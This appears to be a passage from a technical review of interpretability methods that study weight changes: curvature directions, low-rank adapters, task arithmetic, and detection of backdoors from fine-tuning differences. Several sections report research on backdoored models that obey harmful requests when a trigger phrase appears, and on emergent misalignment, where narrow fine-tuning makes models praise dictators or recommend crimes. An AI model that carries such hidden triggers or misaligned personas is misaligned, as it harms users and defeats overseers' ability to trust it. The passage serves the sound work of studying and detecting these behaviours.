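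Earlier studies had found *high* curvature around memorised examples, which seems to contradict these results. Merullo and colleagues attribute this to each memorised example being sensitive to its own directions. Suppose a direction has a curvature of 100 on one input in 10,000 and 0 on the rest. Its average curvature is 0.01, while a direction with a curvature of 1 on every input has an average of 1. Directions used by shared mechanisms therefore have the highest average curvature, and those that matter for only a few inputs are among the flat ones.

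Merullo and colleagues say the flat directions could also contain precise structure that only arithmetic uses, so this result doesn't show that the model memorises its arithmetic. Accuracy also fell on some tasks described as reasoning. On a task about following directions, for example, it fell from 70.8% to 62.4%, perhaps because the task involves counting steps.

The results also suggest caution about using flat directions for edits. *CrispEdit* (2026) restricts edits to directions of low curvature to protect a model's other abilities. *CurvDelta* (2026) similarly combines only the eigenvectors of $G$ and $A$ with small eigenvalues. If $\kappa$ is the highest curvature among the directions it allows, the estimated harm to other behaviour is at most $\tfrac12\kappa\lVert\Delta W\rVert^2$, where $\Delta W$ is the change to the matrix. But a direction that is flat on average may store a rare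 fact or contribute to arithmetic, so the estimate is reliable only if the data used to compute it includes enough examples of whatever the edit should preserve.

### What an average hides

Averaging also makes it harder to separate mechanisms. Take the two-neuron code for three colours again, with red, green and blue equally common and never mixed. The activation matrix is

$$A=\frac13\big(rr^\top+gg^\top+bb^\top\big)=\begin{pmatrix}\tfrac12&0\\0&\tfrac12\end{pmatrix},$$

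where $r$, $g$ and $b$ are the directions of the colours. As with the sum of the bilinear layer's three outputs, every direction is an eigenvector, so the colours can't be recovered. Unequal frequencies wouldn't solve this, because eigenvectors have to be perpendicular and the three colour directions aren't.

The separate gradients still contain the missing information. On a pure green input, the gradient of a matrix that takes the code as input has the form $hg^\top$ for some output vector $h$, so its only input direction is green. A method such as L3D, which has to represent each gradient with few pieces, can recover all three colours. Merullo and colleagues' averages are suited instead to measuring how widely the model uses a direction. Their edit removes many flat directions together and doesn't identify a mechanism for arithmetic or for any particular fact.

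### Joint activity or similar gradients

Curvature could still help group subcomponents after a decomposition has found them. VPD's procedure groups subcomponents that are necessary at the same tokens. One could instead group those whose small changes have similar effects on the output. Mayner compared the two approaches in *Functioning coactivation, not Fisher, recovers published residual-MLP mechanisms*, after predicting that a similarity based on Fisher information would work better. The report is unreviewed work by one person, published on a Goodfire sharing page.

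Mayner used 20 published decompositions of toy networks (15 from SPD and 5 from VPD) for which the correct groups were known. A score of 1 is a perfect grouping, and 0 is no better than chance. The last column covers 27 artificial decompositions in which joint activity carried no useful information.

| Grouped by | Published toy networks | Artificial decompositions |
|---|---|---|
| Joint activity | 0.99 | 0.00 |
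| K-FAC | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| Fisher, from output gradients | −0.01 | 0.36 |

On the published networks, the Fisher method did no better than shuffled data. K-FAC's low score is partly due to the grouping step, since K-FAC gave a pair of subcomponents from the same mechanism a higher similarity than a pair from different mechanisms in 94% of comparisons. On the VPD decompositions, K-FAC scored 0.80, compared with 0.97 for joint activity.

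The toy networks strongly favour joint activity. Each correct group handles one input feature, and the features usually occur separately, so a group's subcomponents are needed together almost by design. Mayner's test on the 67-million-parameter language model is more informative because nobody designed that model's mechanisms. The original plan for this test failed because the text data didn't record which passages came from the same document, so Mayner set the rules for a revised test before looking at its results.

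With 1,024 groups, grouping by joint activity again preserved the model's predictions better than K-FAC or another gradient-based measure when parts of the model were masked. In one example, the model had to continue "After lunch, the businesswoman returned to" with "her". Activating only the groups selected for this behaviour restored 99.9% of the lost log-probability when the groups were based on joint activity, but only 0.1% when they were based on K-FAC. The joint-activity groups also disrupted unrelated text more. Both results could arise if those groups contained more of the subcomponents that the model relies on everywhere, so a fairer test would compare groups with equally large overall effects.

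Gradients may be more useful for describing how training changes a network. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest comparing each training gradient with the subcomponents that VPD has found. For a subcomponent $uv^\top$ and the gradient $ga^\top$ from one token, the overlap is $(u\cdot g)(v\cdot a)$. Researchers might then be able to describe a training step as strengthening some subcomponents, weakening or modifying others, and adding directions that none of them cover.

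## Low-rank weight changes made by fine-tuning

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller, more specialised dataset. Anyone who has the model from before and after can subtract one set of weights from the other. For each matrix, this gives

$$\Delta W=W_{\text{after}}-W_{\text{before}}.$$

Subtracting the original weights from the fine-tuned weights removes whatever fine-tuning left unchanged, so the difference, $\Delta W$, is much easier to study than the whole network. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) used the singular vectors of $\Delta W$ to detect behaviours that fine-tuning had added. When they used the singular vectors of the fine-tuned weights instead, detection was perfect for some models and nearly random for others.

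It also helps if $\Delta W$ has low rank. A low-rank adapter (LoRA) guarantees this, but full fine-tuning, which can change every weight, doesn't. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) cites earlier evidence that full fine-tuning makes changes of far higher rank than LoRAs do. A few directions of a high-rank change may still account for a particular behaviour, but that has to be tested.

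### One number per token

The change a LoRA makes to a matrix $W$ is the product of two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, and has rank at most $r$. Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, write the adapted layer as

$$h=\Big(W+\frac{\alpha}{r}BA\Big)x,$$

where $\alpha$ sets the size of the change. In a rank-one adapter, $B$ is a single write direction $b$ and $A$ a single read direction $a$, so the adapter adds

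$$\alpha\,b\,(a\cdot x)$$

to the output. The direction never changes, and the number $a\cdot x$ gives the adapter's whole contribution at that token. Researchers can look for the texts where this number is largest, as they do with a neuron or a sparse autoencoder's feature. Unlike a learned dictionary, the adapter leaves no reconstruction error, because the number is part of the model's own computation. But it doesn't reveal what later layers do with $b$.

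Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025), in *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, used rank-one adapters to study how a model learns to reason at length before answering. They trained one adapter for each of the seven attention and MLP matrices in every layer of Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct, using 1,000 worked solutions written by the reasoning model DeepSeek R1. Together, the adapters had less than 0.03% as many parameters as the model.

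| Test | Original model | Rank-one adapters | Full fine-tuning | Share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 23.3% | 50.0% | 60.0% | 73% |
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 83.4% | 91.0% | 92.2% | 86% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 49.0% | 58.1% | 59.1% | 90% |

AIME has only 30 problems, so its scores correspond to 7, 15 and 18 correct answers, and the 73% is a rough figure.

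The adapters produce 448 numbers per token. In two examples cherry-picked by Ward and colleagues, one number was large at the word "Wait", which reasoning models often write before checking a step, and another was large at single-letter variables. A language model judged only 22% of the adapter directions to have one clear meaning, about the same as for the original model's neurons. Ward and colleagues then trained a sparse autoencoder, which learns a dictionary of features, on the 448 numbers, and 62% of its roughly 2,000 features passed the same test. A rank-one adapter is therefore easy to measure but not necessarily a good unit of explanation.

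The causal evidence is also mixed. The model still did better than the original without its attention adapters, but without its MLP adapters it did worse than the original on one of the three tests and poorly on the others. This suggests that the MLP adapters matter more, but the score below the original's could also mean that the attention adapters do harm without the MLP adapters they were trained alongside. Steering the model along single adapter directions was inconclusive. It took more than 50 times the normal activation to have a noticeable effect, and the model then tended to keep backtracking.

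### When an adapter is a constant push

Sometimes the number hardly matters, because the adapter has nearly the same effect everywhere. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (Wang, Engels and colleagues, 2025) studies models that learn more from fine-tuning than any example states. For instance, a model trained to pick the riskier of two options may later describe itself as risk-seeking, although no training example used the word "risky".

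One experiment trained rank-64 adapters on single MLP layers of Gemma 3 12B and recorded the vector that each adapter added at 40 tokens, 20 from a training example and 20 from an unrelated passage about the battle of Trafalgar. Almost all pairs of these vectors had a cosine similarity close to 1 or −1, so each adapter was writing along roughly one direction, although its rank allowed up to 64.

Wang and colleagues then replaced the adapter with a steering vector, a fixed vector added to the activations. Vectors extracted from the adapters reproduced much of the behaviour, and vectors trained from scratch matched or outperformed the adapters on most of the tasks. In a model trained to be cautious, the tokens closest to the extracted vector included "lowering", "cautious" and words for "reduce" in several languages.

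They hypothesize that the original model already represents concepts such as risk, and that fine-tuning only pushes its activations towards them. Existing circuits that use these concepts would then produce the other effects. But on a task where the model had to work out a hidden function, vectors trained from different seeds had fairly low similarity. Different vectors can evidently produce the same behaviour, so finding one doesn't identify a unique mechanism.

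The clearest case for existing machinery is a model trained to choose risky options only when the prompt contains a trigger phrase. One would expect this to require a conditional change to the weights. Yet a fixed vector, added to the last token whether or not the trigger was present, gave nearly perfect results on new examples of the same kind. Wang and colleagues suggest how this could work:

1. The trigger's value vectors in some attention heads already happen to point towards risk.
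2. The added vector changes the queries of the last token so that these heads attend to the trigger.
3. Without the trigger, the changed queries have nothing to find, and the model stays cautious.

Replacing the last token's queries with those of the original model in every layer stopped the trigger from working, though this evidence is preliminary. If the explanation is right, the weight change has one simple direction, but the trigger condition depends on attention heads that fine-tuning did not change.

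Bozoukov and colleagues found similar results for models trained to write insecure code. When asked whether their code was secure, models with a rank-one adapter in a single layer gave answers classed as self-aware 85% of the time, compared with 82% for models with a much larger adapter covering all layers. One trained steering vector reached 87%. Models can pass these tests without much self-knowledge. One question in a related task was "Which do you prefer: risk or safety?", and any push towards the concept of risk would produce the expected answer.

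### Emergent misalignment

Rank-one adapters have received the most attention in work on emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow harmful task makes it misbehave on unrelated subjects. Betley and colleagues discovered this in 2025 when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code. The resulting model gave misaligned answers to eight selected questions about 20% of the time. Models trained this way may praise dictators or recommend crimes. The effect largely disappeared when the same code came with an explanation that it was for a security course.

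In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) made the effect easier to study by producing it with a single rank-one adapter, trained on data such as bad medical or risky financial advice. They reported that the adapter's direction turned sharply during training as the model became misaligned. In a companion paper, they extracted a "misalignment direction" by comparing average activations. Adding this direction could make a model misaligned, and removing it could reduce the misalignment. Directions from models trained on different datasets mostly had cosine similarities above 0.8, which suggested that they all represented the same thing.

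Both findings have since run into trouble. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, repeated the rank-one experiment on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct with risky financial advice. To detect turns, they compared the adapter's vector $v_t$ at each training step with its values five steps earlier and later:

$$\cos(v_{t+5}-v_t,\;v_{t-5}-v_t).$$

This measure is −1 if the vector is moving in a straight line and +1 if it reverses. The replication produced a misaligned model and a spike near step 200, but the spike didn't match the onset of misalignment. When the model was trained on good advice and then on bad advice again, the measure rose and fell repeatedly without a clear transition. The replication has its own weakness, because the comparison it describes is between the turn in the rank-one adapter and misalignment scores from a rank-32 adapter. Still, it is a reason not to treat a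 sharp turn as a reliable sign that the model has changed.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, tested whether the direction is shared. For Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct, the directions from medical and financial advice had an average similarity of 0.77, close to the earlier result, but those from medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on medical advice made it *more* misaligned. The earlier agreement may therefore be due in large part to the format of the data, since the advice datasets all consist of people asking for recommendations. In Qwen, rewriting the medical data as code produced a direction with a similarity of 0.46 to the original medical direction.

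Better evidence supports the idea that fine-tuning draws on something already in the model. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) gave Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct identical text under two descriptions of the speaker, one reckless and one cautious. The differences in the model's activations gave a small set of directions, which overlapped strongly across four subjects before any harmful fine-tuning. Removing these directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning lowered broad misalignment from 27.7% of answers to zero, while removing random directions had no effect. Adding the persona directions to the original model raised misalignment to as much as 45.4%.

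However, the removal also stopped the model from learning the bad advice, so it may have blocked the training more generally. The work covers one model and has one author. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) provides some independent support from four models. Fine-tuning on misaligned data strengthened features related to sarcasm, deception and manipulation. Strengthening single features in an aligned model produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. Web documents linked to these features contained recurring stories about villains and domination.

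Nadaf's experiments are also evidence against looking for the behaviour in $\Delta W$ alone. Removing the same directions from the weight gradients, instead of the activations, had almost no effect (26.6% misaligned, compared with 26.7%). Three methods of editing the weights after training also failed. Training apparently does not always change the weights along the directions that carry a behaviour through the model.

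Adapters do more than reuse old features. *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* (2026) found that sparse autoencoders trained on the original model could fail to reconstruct an adapter's contribution, and that the adapter's features were well separated from the original ones at every rank. These results don't rule out the reuse hypothesis, because the trigger experiment suggests that an unfamiliar vector can still activate a familiar circuit. But a dictionary of the original model's features may describe the change poorly.

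### What the rank limit changes

If a rank-one adapter and full fine-tuning produced the same mechanism, the adapter would be a convenient small copy of it. Drake and Eberstadt tested whether they do by training Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code with adapters of different ranks and with full fine-tuning. The last column shows the cosine similarity between the change in the model's activations and a misalignment direction.

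| Training | Broadly misaligned answers | Alignment with the direction |
|---|---|---|
| Rank 1 | 10.4% | +0.17 |
| Rank 8 | 7.4% | not given |
| Rank 32 | 5.1% | +0.11 |
| Rank 64 | 1.3% | +0.05 |
| Full fine-tuning | about 0.3% | −0.10 |

The smallest adapter therefore caused the most misalignment, and full fine-tuning moved the activations slightly the opposite way. Drake and Eberstadt argue that a rank-one adapter has too little freedom to learn insecure code as a separate skill, so the easiest way to lower the training loss is to strengthen a misaligned persona that the model already has. With more freedom, the model can learn something more specific. The rank-64 adapter did write insecure code more often than the rank-one adapter (5.4% compared with 1.4%), which fits this account, although the rate didn't rise steadily with rank.

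The pattern depends on the model and the data. Models with 7 and 14 billion parameters showed little misalignment at any rank when trained on the same code, but full fine-tuning on bad medical advice made about 22% of the 32-billion-parameter model's answers misaligned. Drake and Eberstadt also tried to recover the misalignment from a low-rank slice of the full fine-tuning change, but the result was inconclusive because a slice from training on *secure* code had a similarly small effect.

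The experiment shows that limiting the rank can change what a model learns, as well as how compactly the weights store it. A rank-one adapter that reproduces a behaviour is good evidence that a small weight change can cause it, but showing that ordinary fine-tuning works the same way would also require examining the ordinary fine-tuned model.

### Reading a finished fine-tune

Zhong and Raghunathan's method works on ordinary fine-tuned models. It computes how fine-tuning changed the attention output matrix and the MLP output matrix in every layer, and keeps the write directions of the components with the 20 largest singular values in each change. While the model processes normal text, the method records the highest and lowest cosine similarity between the activations and each direction. It flags any later input whose similarity to a direction falls outside that direction's range, then widens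 the range to include it.

False alarms become rarer as the method processes more text. If normal inputs arrive in random order, the chance that the $n$th one sets a new maximum or minimum along a given direction is at most $2/n$. For $t$ directions, the chance of a new extreme along at least one of them is at most about $2t/n$. A model with 32 layers has 1,280 directions, so this guarantees a false alarm rate below 1% after about 256,000 inputs.

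The main test used models with backdoors, which comply with harmful requests when the prompt contains a secret trigger. In fully fine-tuned models, the method flagged 93% to 100% of the responses to triggered prompts, depending on the trigger type, with false alarm rates below 1%. It did equally well on four of five LoRA models but flagged only 67% for the fifth. Zhong and Raghunathan believe the rate was lower because that model's trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", also occurred in the normal text. Detection was much better with other trigger words.

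That is a strong result for a method that needs no examples of the trigger, and it shows that useful directions can stand out even when the weight change isn't constrained to have low rank. But they aren't always the largest. In one poisoned model, the direction that separated prompts with the trigger from those without it was the twelfth largest in its matrix.

Zhong and Raghunathan also looked for unknown effects of fine-tuning in three public chat models. They ran a million conversations through each model and had a language model describe the most extreme examples for every direction. In Qwen 2.5 7B, 26 descriptions mentioned emoji, compared with two for Llama 3.1 8B and one for OLMo 7B. On 50 prompts where emoji would be appropriate, Qwen used them in 50% of its answers, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%. The method correctly identified Qwen as the heaviest emoji user, but it didn't predict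 that OLMo would use emoji about four times as often as Llama. Around half or more of the descriptions for each model contained the word "multilingual", so many of them were probably not very specific.

These directions show that something unusual is happening and sometimes what it concerns. They don't show how the model recognises a trigger or why it then complies. Explaining that would require tracing the read directions and the layers on either side.

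### Adding and subtracting whole changes

One can also use a weight change without looking inside it. Ilharco and colleagues introduced this approach in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022). They put the differences for all the weights into one long vector, the task vector, and added a multiple of it to a model with the same architecture:

$$\tau=\theta_{\text{after}}-\theta_{\text{before}},\qquad\theta_{\text{new}}=\theta+\lambda\tau.$$

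Adding the task vector to the original model with $\lambda=1$ gives the fine-tuned model, and a negative $\lambda$ is meant to suppress what the model learned in fine-tuning. Adding the vectors for several tasks can give one model that does them all. Vectors can also be combined by analogy, which *When is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?* (2025) writes as $\tau_A+(\tau_B-\tau_C)$. To get formal French, for example, one might take the vector for informal French and add the difference between the vectors for formal and informal English.

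Later work has made the tests stricter. *Efficient Model Editing with Task-Localized Sparse Fine-tuning* (2025) counts a subtraction as successful only if the model keeps at least 95% of its performance on a separate control task, and it compares merged models with models fine-tuned for each task alone. According to *Escaping Optimization Stagnation* (2025), merged models still don't routinely match those separate models. Zhong and Raghunathan also cite a 2025 result by Cao and colleagues, who moved the effects of instruction training from one model to another by adding the weight difference, without needing to know what the difference contained.

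*On the Emergence of Cross-Task Linearity in the Pretraining-Finetuning Paradigm* (2024) found that, in the models it studied, the internal features after adding two task vectors were approximately a combination of the features from adding each one separately. This explains why adding one task vector doesn't destroy the model's ability to do the other task, but not how the model does either task.

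Subtraction is harder to interpret because it depends on how training reached a behaviour, as the two-weight network with the output $w_1w_2x$ shows. Suppose both weights start at 1, and fine-tuning has to raise the output from $x$ to $4x$:

| Fine-tuned weights | Task vector | Output after adding it | Output after subtracting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(2,2)$ | $(1,1)$ | $4x$ | $0$ |
| $(4,1)$ | $(3,0)$ | $4x$ | $-2x$ |

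The two fine-tuned networks behave identically, but subtracting one task vector turns the output off and subtracting the other reverses it. Neither subtraction restores the original. A drop in some behaviour after a subtraction therefore doesn't show that the vector contained only the mechanism for that behaviour.

Adding separately trained weight changes can also miss effects that appear only when a model learns several things together. Nadaf spread a fixed amount of bad advice over four subjects and found more broad misalignment than merging such changes could account for, even after allowing for the greater variety of the data.
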